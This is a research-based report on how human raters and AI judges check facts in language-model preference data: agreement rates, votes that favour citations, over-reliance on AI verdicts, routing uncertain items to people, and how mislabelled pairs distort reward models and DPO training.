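What developers gain in return is a question that raters can answer more consistently. Two of Niu's annotators judged every answer, and they agreed on whether it contained unsupported material 91.8% of the time. About 43% of the answers did. If both annotators had assigned that share of labels at random, they would have agreed 51% of the time, so their agreement corrected for chance is

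(0.918 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) = 0.83

Agreement among Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers was only 0.64 on whether an answer contained a factual error. The comparison is loose, because Niu's annotators had relevant degrees and earned 25 dollars an hour, and their source texts averaged only 381 words. Niu's annotators also agreed less often (78.8%) on which words were unsupported. The advantage seems to shrink with technical sources, as annotators of the GPT-3 medical summaries had an average agreement of 0.59.

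Niu and colleagues found far more statements that the source didn't mention than statements it contradicted. Sometimes the model treated missing information as a "no", for example by reporting that a restaurant lacked a feature when the data left that field blank. Raters who scan a source only for contradictions will miss most of these unsupported claims.

An unsupported claim may still be true. When an answer said that a restaurant took credit cards and the source didn't mention payment, Niu's annotators marked the claim as a hallucination but also tagged it as possibly true. The second tag would be useful in preference comparisons, because without it a model loses credit for adding a correct and helpful fact from its own knowledge. Some developers may want to penalize such additions, since models often get these details wrong, but that should be a deliberate choice.

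A claim can also be false even when it is cited honestly and its source supports it. Suppose that 95% of claims with a supporting source are true. If errors are independent, an answer with ten such claims is free of errors only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). Raters who judge only whether sources support the claims would give every such answer full marks.

### Votes for answers with more citations

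Raters who don't open the sources may give credit for the citations alone. Anthropic's raters often preferred replies with web addresses that didn't work, and Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) found a similar tendency on a much larger scale in *Search Arena*. They ran a public website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and voted for the answer they preferred. Most of the models could search the web. In seven weeks the researchers collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes from 11,650 users in 136 countries.

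Miroyan and colleagues used the same kind of regression as the Chatbot Arena leaderboard. For about 800 of the conversations, they also used a language model to classify the page cited for each claim as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant. The last column below converts each weight into the chance that an answer would win with one more unit of that feature, if it would otherwise win half the time. This assumes that one unit is a standard deviation, as is usual.

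| Feature of the answer | Weight | Chance of winning |
|---|---:|---:|
| Length | 0.334 | 58% |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 55% |
| Claims with a supporting citation | 0.285 | 57% |
| Claims with an irrelevant citation | 0.273 | 57% |
| Claims with a contradicting citation | Not significant | – |

Irrelevant citations were associated with almost as many extra votes as supporting ones. If voters had been opening the links and penalising citations that didn't back up the claim, the difference should have been larger. Miroyan and colleagues conclude that the mere presence of citations may sway users.

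The effects are modest, and they are correlations. Answers with more citations probably drew on more material, and one model, sonar-pro, won 63.9% of its comparisons when it retrieved a large amount of web content and 57.6% when it retrieved a medium amount. Voters may therefore have favored answers with more citations partly because those answers were better. The "irrelevant" label is broad enough to include tangential sources and claims that stray only slightly from the cited page, which a reader might still find useful. Contradicting citations showed no effect, but they may have been too rare or too varied for one to show up in 800 conversations.

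Voters' preferences among sources weren't a good guide to reliability either. Answers that cited social media won slightly more often (a weight of 0.057) and answers that cited Wikipedia won slightly less often (−0.071), with the number of citations held constant. Miroyan and colleagues examined some of the losing answers and suggest that Wikipedia articles can be too broad for the question or too out of date for one about current events. If so, voters may have been right to prefer other sources. Either way, their preference reflects how useful a page was and is weak evidence of whether it was correct.

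These voters were members of the public using the site for their own purposes. Nobody told them to check facts or paid them to do it, and only about a fifth of their prompts asked for a simple fact. Their votes still weren't random, since experts agreed with them 68% of the time on a sample of 100 when neither declared a tie. But the results show what people reward when left to themselves, and trained raters with time to open links could behave differently. A developer who collects training data from ordinary users' votes can't assume they will check the links, and training on those votes rewards a model for adding citations whether or not they fit.

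Good models already select their sources. Miroyan and colleagues found that reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, cited fewer sources than similar models that don't. In their working notes, the reasoning models ranked the pages they found and discarded irrelevant ones. The three best models on the site each won more than 60% of their comparisons on average, and the researchers credit reasoning for part of this. So voters can prefer a well-chosen set of sources, even though extra citations help an answer when other things are equal.

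### What to open and what to record

A citation counts as evidence only if the rater opens the page and finds the passage that bears on the claim. The rater should read at least the full paragraph around that passage and look for a later qualification or correction. A highlighted quotation can help the rater find the passage, but it can't replace the page. If the page backs the claim and the comparison depends on that claim, the rater should also look for one source that the model didn't choose, because the cited page can't reveal evidence that the model left out.

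The ultrasound claim would give a record like this one:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Weeks 20 to 32 give the best 3D ultrasound pictures |
| Page | Address, and the date on which the rater opened it |
| Deciding passage | "the best pictures are between 24 and 30 weeks" |
| Does the page support the claim? | No, it contradicts it |
| Is the claim true? | Wrong according to this page; confirm elsewhere if the choice depends on it |

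Raters who record support and truth separately can report that a claim is correct but its citation doesn't support it, or that the source supports the claim but is wrong. If the form has one box for both, raters will have to guess which one the developer cares about.

The entry for support needs four options: the page supports the claim, contradicts it, doesn't address it, or wouldn't open. Raters need the third option because many bad citations are irrelevant to the claim, which neither "correct" nor "incorrect" describes. The fourth keeps raters from treating a paywalled article as an invented one. A rater who can't open a page should search for its title and leave the citation unsettled if the work exists.

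Niwa and colleagues' guidelines include several smaller rules that prevent disputes. Annotators could use only the linked page, not pages it linked to, and could not use any page that required a login or payment. When the evidence was in a table, they copied the column heading along with the value, because a reader couldn't interpret "24" without it. They could also list pages that hadn't helped them settle a claim, so that colleagues didn't have to repeat the reading. If a claim was false, they marked the shortest piece of text that had to be corrected to make it true.

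Raters may have no sentence to quote when they check a claim that something did not happen, such as that an agency has made no announcement about a subject. Niwa's annotators accepted such a claim if none of the supplied pages mentioned an announcement, and explained this in a comment. A rater who searches the open web should list the searches and the places checked, including the agency's own website, so that a colleague can judge whether they would have found an announcement if one existed.

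Verdicts are easy to check when annotators record the passages behind them. Niwa and colleagues gave two new annotators 50 of the claims, along with the passages the original annotators had recorded. Both chose the original factuality label for 94% of the claims. With only 50 claims, the true rate could be anywhere from about 84% to 98%. The new annotators saw only the recorded passages, so their agreement shows that those passages justified the verdicts, but not that a new search would have led to the same verdicts.

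The records also show how much time the task needs. If raters check three deciding claims and one random claim in each answer, they check eight claims per pair. This takes 24 minutes at Niwa's rate and costs about 6.40 dollars in wages at 16 dollars an hour, not counting the search for independent sources. A developer who can pay for only 15 minutes per pair should cut the number of claims to five and let raters answer "cannot decide" when those five don't settle the comparison.

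## Giving raters an AI fact-checking assistant

Raters spend much of a fact-check looking for evidence. An AI assistant can do this for them by searching the web for each claim and picking out the relevant passages, and it can also give a verdict. But raters who see the verdict often accept it even when it is wrong, a problem called over-reliance. Developers therefore have to decide how much of the assistant's output to show raters and which items need a human rater at all.

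### Checking an answer claim by claim

A common procedure comes from SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator that Wei and colleagues published in 2024. Suppose an answer about the Suez Canal says, "It opened in 1869 and has no locks." A language model processes the sentence in four steps:

1. Split it into single claims: "It opened in 1869" and "It has no locks."
2. Rewrite each claim so that it makes sense by itself: "The Suez Canal opened in 1869."
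3. Search the web for each rewritten claim.
4. Judge whether the search results support it.

SAFE also leaves out claims that are irrelevant to the question. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* adapts SAFE to compare two answers and keeps those claims, because a false detail counts against an answer even if nobody asked for it.

Each step can introduce an error. Splitting may turn "Critics said the canal would never pay" into "The canal would never pay", a different and false claim. Rewriting may attach "it" to the wrong canal. In the last step, the adapted version relies on the model's own judgment of the search results, so the model can judge a false statement well supported if many websites repeat it.

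In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) built a similar assistant at Google DeepMind by training Gemini 1.5 Pro on human-written fact-checks. The assistant splits a sentence into claims, searches for each one, and quotes the most useful passages as evidence. Then it explains what the evidence shows and gives a verdict on each claim and on the whole sentence. A separate program checks that every quote appears word for word in the search results.

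The researchers ran the assistant 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted runs and took the majority verdict. They used the share of remaining runs that agreed with the majority as the assistant's confidence. For example, if 20 of 33 usable runs return "accurate", the assistant gives that verdict with 61% confidence. This confidence measures how consistent the runs are, so it is useful only if more consistent verdicts are also more often right, as they were in this study.

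### Verdicts, explanations or only the evidence

Jain and colleagues tested the assistant on 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three people with training in fact-checking had labeled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority verdict became the gold label. The researchers recruited raters through Prolific, a website for finding study participants, and screened them for general competence but not for fact-checking skill. Raters saw the whole answer but judged a single sentence, which they could research online.

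Without help, individual raters matched the gold label 75.1% of the time, while the assistant's verdicts matched it 87.7% of the time. The assistance experiments therefore focused on 280 sentences where the assistant's confidence was 62% or less. Its verdicts on these were right only 60.5% of the time, so raters had a chance to improve on them.

Ten separate groups, averaging 72 people each, rated such sentences. One group had no assistance, and the other nine saw different parts of the assistant's output. The table shows five of the ten groups. The paper doesn't state the 45% figure in its text, but it follows from the other figures.

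| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | Assistant's verdict right | Assistant's verdict wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotes | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotes, explanation and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Two full outputs arguing for opposite verdicts | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

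Raters who saw the explanation and verdicts did best when the assistant was right and much worse than unassisted raters when it was wrong, so the two effects nearly cancelled out. Adding the confidence score didn't solve this over-reliance, although it warned raters that the assistant was unsure. Raters who also saw the score were right 84% of the time when the assistant was right, but still did significantly worse than unassisted raters when it was wrong. Raters also over-relied on the assistant when they saw a verdict and confidence score without an explanation.

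Showing raters search results together with selected quotes was the only combination that helped them when the assistant was right and didn't hurt them when it was wrong. Search results alone made little difference, so selecting quotes seems to matter. Without the quotes, a rater still has to find the relevant sentence in a page of results.

The harm from verdicts with explanations is better established than the benefit of quotes. When nine kinds of assistance are compared, one may appear to help by chance. The overall gain from quotes had a p-value of 0.023, but the usual correction for nine comparisons requires a value below about 0.006. The drop in accuracy among raters who saw wrong verdicts with explanations had a p-value below 0.001.

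The experiment also didn't test the effect of misleading quotes. Jain and colleagues sorted the results by whether the assistant's final verdict was right. Hiding the verdict helps when the assistant has drawn the wrong conclusion from good evidence. But if the assistant found only pages that repeat a myth, the rater would still see that bad evidence with the verdict hidden.

### How a wrong explanation persuades

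An earlier experiment with a weaker model produced the same pattern. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), 80 crowdworkers each judged 20 claims, half of them false, from a game in which people write statements meant to fool others. One group saw only the claim. A second also saw ten passages from Wikipedia, a third saw an explanation that GPT-3.5 had written from those passages, and a fourth saw both. A fifth group saw one explanation of why the claim was true and another of why it was false. The table splits the results by whether the single explanation reached the right verdict.

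| What participants saw | Accuracy when the explanation was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Ten passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |

People who read a wrong explanation did worse than people who saw only the claim. Many said that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or that they knew nothing about the subject and had to trust it. Those who resisted a wrong explanation had most often noticed that it contradicted itself. For example, one explanation said that a claim about a judge's place of death and burial was false, then gave details that confirmed the claim. Newer models probably contradict themselves less often, so readers may find it harder to notice when the models are wrong.

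These results also suggest when an explanation is worth showing. If p is the share of explanations that are right, readers of explanations and readers of passages do equally well when

0.87p + 0.35(1 − p) = 0.79p + 0.54(1 − p)

which gives p = 0.70. Above that, explanations do better on average, and below it passages do. GPT-3.5's explanations were right 78% of the time, and average accuracy was nearly the same with explanations (74%) as with passages (73%). In the uncertain cases that Jain and colleagues gave to raters, the assistant was right only 60.5% of the time, so it makes sense that raters did better with the quotes alone. The 70% threshold needn't hold for other tasks, but a developer can calculate one from their own test.

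Explanations are faster to use than passages. In the study by Si and colleagues, participants took about one minute per claim with an explanation and two and a half with passages. Participants given both took slightly longer than those given passages alone and were no more accurate. In the study by Jain and colleagues, raters with any form of assistance were slower than unassisted raters. The unassisted raters could search the web for as long or as little as they liked, so the assistant's output may have given assisted raters more to read without replacing much searching.

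Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, found that people relied too much on AI explanations even when the source was a single short article. They asked 162 people whether answers that an AI system had extracted from science news articles were correct, and made 30% of the answers wrong. The group given the full article accepted 71.5% of the answers, the group given the three most relevant paragraphs accepted 64.7%, and the group given an AI explanation accepted 86.5%, although only 70% were correct.

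Their overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between groups, at 85.7%, 83.1% and 80.8%, but these averages hide a large difference in the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that people accept. If f is that rate, then

acceptance − accuracy = 0.3(2f − 1)

For the group with explanations, the left side is 0.865 − 0.808 = 0.057, so f is about 60%. The same calculation gives 26% for people with the full article and 19% for people with the three paragraphs. The group with explanations also accepted about 98% of the correct answers, which is why its overall accuracy looked respectable. A developer who reported only average accuracy would miss that this group let through more than half of the errors.

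The instructions probably enlarged this effect. Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but they had asked the model to justify the answer. It sometimes explained why the answer was wrong instead. An assistant that actually checked for errors would mislead people less often, but people can't tell from a fluent justification how thoroughly the model checked.

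Not every experiment finds that explanations cause over-reliance. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 participants an AI verdict on each of eight claims, with two evidence documents one click away. Participants saw an explanation of the verdict, an explanation of the system's uncertainty, or neither. The kind of explanation made no significant difference to how often they accepted the verdict. Overall, they accepted 73.4% of correct verdicts and 35.7% of wrong ones.

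Easy access to evidence may explain why. Nearly two thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim. But every group had the documents, so the study can't show what would have happened without them. Participants could also choose "Do more research" instead of deciding whether the claim was true, which gave them an easy way to avoid accepting a verdict they doubted. Participants in the experiment by Si and colleagues had to answer true or false, and those given evidence alongside the explanation had about 1,900 words of evidence to read. Explanations still reduced the share of people who opened all the evidence in the study by Warren and colleagues, from 83% in the group without an explanation to 55% and 57% in the groups with one.

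Showing raters the assistant's reasoning can also increase their trust in it without making that trust more justified. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), a study of 22 people using an automatic fact-checker, participants trusted the tool more when they could see its reasoning. One participant, however, stopped using it for the rest of the session after an early mistake. The checker labeled a claim unverifiable in only one of 79 cases, and never for the claim that the researchers considered unverifiable. A rater who relies on such a tool will see a definite answer when the correct one is "cannot decide".

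Showing people arguments for both sides, a simple form of debate, reduces over-reliance but hasn't made them more accurate than showing them evidence alone. When the claim is false, the model may have to invent something to defend it. In one example from Si and colleagues, a claim ranked the baseball manager Joe Torre third in career wins. The argument for the claim repeated the false ranking as fact, while the argument against it correctly ranked him fifth. A reader who doesn't check the ranking can only judge the arguments by their wording. Jain and colleagues note that their version of debate showed raters twice as much text as any other form of assistance, which may have led raters to ignore it. They also note that they hadn't trained the model to argue both sides.

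The safest design for ordinary raters therefore shows them quotes with links to the source pages, but no verdict or explanation. The assistant should look for evidence both for and against each claim. If the developer also wants raters to use the verdict, raters can record their own judgment before seeing it. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which this reduced over-reliance, but they didn't test it themselves.

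### Sending raters only the uncertain cases

People working with an AI assistant often do worse than the assistant alone. In the study by Si and colleagues, people who read the AI's explanations were right 74% of the time, while the explanations were right 78% of the time. An earlier OpenAI system, CriticGPT, wrote critiques to help people find errors in code. According to Jain and colleagues, it outperformed individual people, but people who worked with it did no better than it did alone. If the AI is better on most items, a developer can let it decide those and use raters only where they do better.

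Jain and colleagues route items by confidence. When the assistant's confidence is above a threshold, its verdict stands, and otherwise raters decide. Let q be the share of items that the AI keeps, a its accuracy on those items, and h the raters' accuracy on the rest. Then

total accuracy = q × a + (1 − q) × h

Suppose the AI handles 70% of items itself and gets 95% of them right, and raters get 75% of the rest right. Overall accuracy is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 89%. Whether that improves on the AI alone depends on how the AI would have done on the items it passed to raters. If it would have got 60% of them right, its accuracy alone would be 84.5%, and the raters add 4.5 points. If it would have got 75% right, they add nothing.

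Routing can fail in several ways:

- **Confidence may say little about accuracy.** If the same AI is right 84.5% of the time whether its confidence is high or low, the total falls to 0.7 × 0.845 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.82. Routing then does worse than the AI alone.
- **People may find the same items hard.** If their accuracy on the uncertain items is only 60%, the total is 84.5%, and the developer has paid for ratings that changed nothing.
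- **The AI may be confidently wrong.** In the example, 5% of the items it keeps have the wrong verdict, or 3.5% of all items, and no rater will see them. All 50 runs may agree simply because they found the same unreliable page.

In the actual study, raters judged the 280 sentences the AI was uncertain about, about 15% of the total. A majority vote of unassisted raters was right on 71.3% of them, compared with 60.5% for the AI. Using the raters' verdicts on these sentences raised accuracy on the whole set from 87.7% to 89.3%, a gain of about 30 sentences. The figures imply that the AI was wrong on roughly 125 of the sentences it kept, more than half of all its errors. Jain and colleagues chose the threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, so the gain may be smaller on new sentences.

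A developer can look for confident errors by sending raters a random sample of the items the AI would otherwise handle alone. If careful raters find five wrong verdicts in a sample of 100, the true error rate is probably between 2% and 11%. The raters should not see the AI's verdicts, or they may over-rely on them in the audit too. The developer should repeat the audit when the model or the kind of question changes, because the AI's confidence may track its accuracy on history questions but not on medical ones.

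If errors on single sentences are independent, all the verdicts on a ten-sentence answer would be right only about 32% of the time. Many of the mistakes won't change which of two answers is rated better, but the study didn't measure preference comparisons.

### Practice and pay change the result

The best result in the study came from combining routing with quotes. When raters who saw search results and quotes decided the uncertain sentences by majority vote, total accuracy reached 91.3%, two points higher than with unassisted raters. But the unassisted ratings came from the first round of experiments, while the assisted ones came from a later round that was open to everyone who had taken part before. The assisted raters may have done better partly because they had more practice.

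A third round allows a fairer comparison, because assisted and unassisted raters from the same pool worked at the same time. By then, unassisted raters were right 82.7% of the time on the full set, up from 75.1% in the first round. With routing, total accuracy was 90.3% without assistance and 90.5% with search results and quotes, a difference of about four sentences. The full output with a confidence score now reduced individual raters' accuracy on the uncertain sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

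Jain and colleagues conclude that assistance has to change as raters improve. Raters who have learned to search effectively may gain little from the assistant's quotes, and a wrong verdict can hurt their accuracy more. Some of the improvement could also have come from weaker raters dropping out. Either way, a benefit measured with new raters may be gone a few months later, so developers need to repeat the comparison with unassisted raters.

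Paying for accuracy didn't prevent over-reliance. In another experiment, raters earned a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they completed at least six ratings and got at least 80% right. Unassisted accuracy on the uncertain sentences was 68.9% with the bonus and 67.3% without it, a difference that could be chance. The bonus did seem to help unassisted raters on the hardest sentences, where the AI's verdict was wrong (67.1% with the bonus, 61.4% without). But among raters offered the bonus, those who saw the AI's explanations and verdicts still did much worse on these sentences than those who worked unassisted. They apparently trusted the assistant even though they wanted to be accurate.

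### AI judges that look things up

If the assistant can gather evidence and reach a verdict, a developer may let it compare the answers too. Such an AI judge costs less than a person and doesn't get tired, but it can favour polished writing just as people do. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* tests whether tools help such a judge. The judge can check facts by web search, run code or check mathematics. It decides which of these tools would be useful for each answer, runs them, then compares the answers using the results. If no tool seems useful, an ordinary AI judge makes the choice instead.

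On the LongFact pairs with planted errors, human annotators chose the more accurate answer in about 77% of the comparisons they decided. A GPT-4o judge with a simple prompt did so 63% of the time without tools and 81% with them. Another GPT-4o judge used a fuller prompt from the ArenaHard benchmark, with more detailed instructions, including one to write its own answer before comparing the two it was given. This judge reached 78% without tools, and adding them raised its score only to 80%.

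The scores of 81% and 80% came from almost the same judge. The researchers reused its tool results and final decisions in both comparisons and changed only the ordinary judge that took over when no tool seemed useful, which happened for 2.2% of the pairs. The experiment therefore compares one tool-using judge with two simpler ones, and it can't show how well the tools would work if the final decision also used the fuller prompt. With only 100 pairs, a lead of two or three points is only two or three pairs and could easily be chance.

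The large jump from 63% to 78% shows that instructions can help an AI judge more than they are likely to help a rater who doesn't know the facts. GPT-4o had probably learned many of the names and dates in these answers during training, and writing its own answer may have helped it use them in the comparison. For example, if its own answer gives the Leaning Tower of Pisa eight storeys, an answer that gives nine is easier to spot.

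If this explanation is right, a better prompt will also fail on some errors that models make themselves. The researchers planted the errors by hand, so the judge often knew the correct facts. When a model makes its own mistake, a judge with similar training may share the false belief, write it into its own answer and prefer the answer that agrees. A web search could expose that mistake, but the prompt alone couldn't, so a fair comparison of the two also needs errors that models made themselves.

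An outside check can make a large difference on programming tasks. The GPT-4o judge with the fuller prompt chose a correct solution over a faulty one written by GPT-4 only 38% of the time, worse than guessing. The researchers suggest that AI judges may favour text that resembles their own. With tools, the score rose to 72%. On difficult school mathematics problems, however, the judge with the fuller prompt did better than every judge that used tools.

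When the researchers gave the GPT-4o judge a search engine and a code interpreter but left out the fixed sequence of steps, its judgments didn't improve notably on any of four test sets. With the fuller prompt, it also often failed to give its verdict in the required format. Newer models may need less guidance, but for GPT-4o, as for human raters, having a search engine didn't guarantee a proper fact-check. The tool records should show which claims the judge looked up and what it found.

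A judge with a fact-checking tool may also use it when factual accuracy shouldn't decide the choice. Some test prompts asked for harmful help, and the right choice was the answer that refused. The judge sometimes fact-checked both answers and chose the more factually correct one over the refusal. The researchers sampled 30 errors on subjects the tools weren't meant for and found that the judge had used an unsuitable tool in nine of them. They recommend using each tool only on tasks where it is known to help. For fact-checking, that means first deciding whether the model should answer the question.

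## Turning rater verdicts into a training signal

A rater may spend half an hour finding out that an answer gives the wrong date, but training usually uses only the rater's choice between answers. What the language model learns then depends on how often raters choose the correct answer, how the developer combines their votes, and whether the developer also uses the errors they found as a separate signal.

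### How small majorities become large changes

In the ambulance example, the correct answer won 54%, 58% or 78% of comparisons, depending on how many raters noticed the error and acted on it. A reward model that fits these votes exactly sets the difference between the two rewards to the log-odds of winning:

r(correct) − r(wrong) = ln(P / (1 − P))

The three win rates give differences of 0.16, 0.32 and 1.27. If only a quarter of raters notice the error, the correct answer wins 45% of the time and the difference is −0.20, so the reward model scores the wrong answer higher.

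Training the language model then amplifies these differences. The model maximises its reward, while a penalty of strength β keeps it close to where it started. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, give the standard formula for the result. For two answers A and B, it implies

new odds = old odds × e^((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

The table assumes that β is 0.1 and that the model was equally likely to give either answer before training.

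| Raters who notice the error | Correct answer wins | Reward difference | Correct answer after training |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 25% | 45% | −0.20 | 12% |
| 40% | 54% | 0.16 | 83% |
| 40%, and all act on it | 58% | 0.32 | 96% |
| 80% | 78% | 1.27 | Over 99.9% |

Real training may stop well short of this result, but the table shows that the sign of the difference can matter more than its size. Raising detection from 40% to 80% moves the correct answer from 83% to almost 100%, while lowering detection to 25% drops the correct answer to 12%.

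Ferrara and colleagues observed similar amplification in an experiment with simulated raters. They signed each answer with a first name and biased the raters towards certain names. When two answers differed only in the name, the favoured name won about 67% of the votes. They then trained a small model on the comparisons using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which doesn't need a separate reward model. After training, the model signed with a favoured name 99% of the time, up from 52%.

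### When more votes make the signal worse

Developers often collect several votes on each pair and keep the majority verdict. More votes cancel out occasional slips, but not a preference that the raters share. Taking the majority of three independent raters raises a win rate of 54% to 56%, but lowers a win rate of 45% to about 43%. With 101 raters, the 45% falls to 16%.

A developer can instead let one documented error outweigh the votes. If each of three raters has a 25% chance of noticing the error, at least one of them does so 58% of the time (1 − 0.75³). When none of them notices, the majority picks the correct answer about 22% of the time. If a documented error always decides the comparison, the correct answer wins

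0.58 + 0.42 × 0.22 = 0.67

The same three raters now produce a reward difference of about 0.7 in favour of the correct answer, instead of 0.3 against it. But this rule also increases false alarms. If each rater has a 5% chance of wrongly reporting an error in the correct answer, at least one of the three will do so 14% of the time. A second person should therefore check the source and confirm the error before it affects the reward.

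### What random mistakes do to a reward model

Wu, whose swap experiment tested whether people notice a changed choice, also measured how much damage bad labels do. He took 160,800 comparisons from Anthropic's dataset and swapped the chosen and rejected answers in a random 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of them. He then trained reward models of two sizes, 86 million and 2 billion parameters, on the results and tested them on 8,552 other comparisons with unaltered labels.

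He measured the signal as the average gap in reward between the chosen answer and the rejected one. Swapping 16.3% of the labels halved this gap in the smaller model, and swapping 32.6% halved it in the larger one. Developers usually look instead at accuracy, which is how often the chosen answer gets the higher reward. In the smaller model, accuracy fell by only 0.9 points with 10% of labels swapped, 2.5 with 20% and 4.5 with 30%. With 50% swapped, which leaves no information in the labels, it fell by 17.4 points.

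Arithmetic explains most of this. If a share x of the labels is swapped at random, a win rate of P becomes

0.5 + (1 − 2x)(P − 0.5)

If 30% of the labels are swapped, the better answer's win rate falls from 78% to 61%, and the reward difference falls from 1.27 to 0.46. The better answer still has the higher reward, so accuracy doesn't change. For this pair, the difference halves when about 23% of the labels are swapped, a rate between Wu's two figures.

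As the labels got worse, the smaller model's rewards followed length more closely. The correlation between reward and length rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of the labels swapped. At 50% it fell back to 0.15 because the rewards were clustered near zero, but their order still followed length, with a rank correlation of 0.39.

Wu then had the reward models choose the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and scored the choices with the model trained on unswapped labels. The model trained with 50% of labels swapped chose no better than chance, but the rewards it gave its own choices kept rising as it had more answers to choose from. A developer watching only those rewards would have thought the choices were steadily improving. The scoring model was trained on ordinary raters' labels, so this experiment doesn't show whether the chosen answers were true.

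Raters who favour assertive answers reverse the reward difference in pairs where the wrong answer sounds more confident, whereas random label swaps shrink every difference but don't reverse any until half the labels are wrong. The reward model can also learn the raters' bias, since tone is much easier to recognise than truth. If the same raters had labelled the held-out comparisons, accuracy on those wouldn't fall, because a reward model with their bias would predict their choices well. The developer therefore needs test pairs whose labels come from a fact-check.

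In Wu's experiments, it also mattered which labels were wrong. When he swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward differences, the smaller model's preference changed in 40% of test comparisons. Swapping the 30% with the largest differences changed it in 23%, and swapping a random 30% changed it in about 20%. He didn't test labels that were wrong because of tone.

### Vetoes, missing verdicts and dropped pairs

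Under the directive proposed earlier, an answer with a verified major error cannot beat an answer without one. If both answers have major errors, neither wins. The developer can then drop the pair, or compare each answer with a correct one and record both as losses.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) turns an even stricter veto into an automatic reward. An answer scores 1 if retrieved evidence supports everything in it, and 0 otherwise. This is simple and doesn't reward the model for adding facts, but it favours short answers, as does any rule that rejects an answer for a single error. To preserve good detailed answers, the method relies on the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

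When raters can't settle a claim that decides the comparison, the developer shouldn't record a tie. A tie would train the reward model to score the two answers equally, even though the raters don't know whether they are equally good. A separate "unable to verify" label distinguishes these pairs from ties, so the developer can leave any that specialists can't settle out of the training data.

Dropping every comparison that contains an unsettled claim can remove a lot of data. If a comparison depends on three claims and each has a 29% chance of being unsettled, as in Niwa's data, 64% of comparisons contain at least one. Dropping them also changes the mix of subjects. Suppose 30% of comparisons concern medicine, and the developer drops 64% of those but only 20% of the rest. Medicine's share of the data then falls to 16%, so the model gets less correction on a subject where errors can do serious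 harm.

### Correcting for length and formatting

A developer can also leave the verdicts alone and estimate how much of each one is due to presentation. BA-DPO, the method that Ferrara and colleagues propose, adds a bias term to the log-odds that a rater prefers one answer:

log-odds = difference in reward + θ × difference in the attribute

The attribute can be anything a program can read from the answer, such as whether it is much longer than its rival, but the developer has to name it in advance. The method then learns θ, the raters' bias, together with the language model. If θ is 0.8, close to the value learned for length in the smaller model tested, the bias partly predicts a win by the longer answer. At the start of training, that win therefore has a weight of 0.31, while a win by the shorter answer has 0.69. Without the correction, both would have a weight of 0.5.

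Ferrara and colleagues tested this on 30,847 judgments by 227 real annotators. Ordinary DPO lengthened the smaller model's answers by 96 tokens and an 8-billion-parameter model's by 68. BA-DPO removed about half of each increase. With simulated raters biased towards certain names, it removed 81% to 95% of the shift. R-DPO, an older method that corrects only for length, removed 77% to 89% of the added tokens but overcorrected, so the trained models tended to favour the shorter of two answers. At its published strength, R-DPO also cut the smaller model's answers to 138 tokens and left them with more formatting than ordinary DPO did.

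BA-DPO can't distinguish a bias that raters share from a legitimate preference. Ferrara and colleagues prove that if all raters favour longer answers, the votes look the same whether length is a bias or a merit. The developer has to decide which it is, and by default the method keeps the starting model's tendencies. Assertiveness raises the same problem, because a model may sound more confident when it is right.

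Ferrara and colleagues didn't test assertiveness or check whether answers became more accurate. In the ambulance example, if a quarter of raters notice the error, completely removing the preference for assertive answers would raise the correct answer's win rate from 45% to 60%. Reducing that preference only from 70% to 60% would raise the win rate to 52.5%. The correction can only reduce the harm from missed errors, because it doesn't supply the facts that raters missed.

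### A separate reward for facts

In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) scored accuracy and helpfulness separately. They trained Llama-2 70B with AI-generated preferences instead of human ones. For each prompt, the model wrote four answers and rated their helpfulness from 1 to 5, based on how well they followed the instructions. The researchers used these scores to build preference pairs. If the prompt called for facts, a second reward model split each answer into claims, looked them up and calculated the share that was correct. The answers with the highest and lowest shares became an additional pair. The researchers dropped this pair if the two answers' helpfulness scores differed by more than half a point, to avoid teaching the model to be accurate but unhelpful.

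The table shows the average number of correct and false facts in the model's biographies, and how often its answers to general prompts beat those of the model trained only on ordinary pairs.

| Training | Correct facts | False facts | Win rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before preference training | 21.1 | 26.8 | 27.1% |
| Ordinary pairs | 24.6 | 35.0 | 50% |
| Factuality pairs only | 19.8 | 23.9 | 40.8% |
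| Both kinds of pair | 23.7 | 30.3 | 51.7% |
| Both, after factuality-aware fine-tuning | 25.9 | 28.5 | 51.2% |

Ordinary preference training made the model more helpful, but added 8.2 false facts per biography along with 3.5 correct ones. Training on factuality pairs alone reduced the errors, but also made the answers less detailed and less helpful. Using both kinds of pair produced 4.7 fewer false facts than ordinary training and only 0.9 fewer correct ones. For the last row, the model had also learned from its own answers to factual prompts, instead of answers written by people, in the earlier fine-tuning stage.

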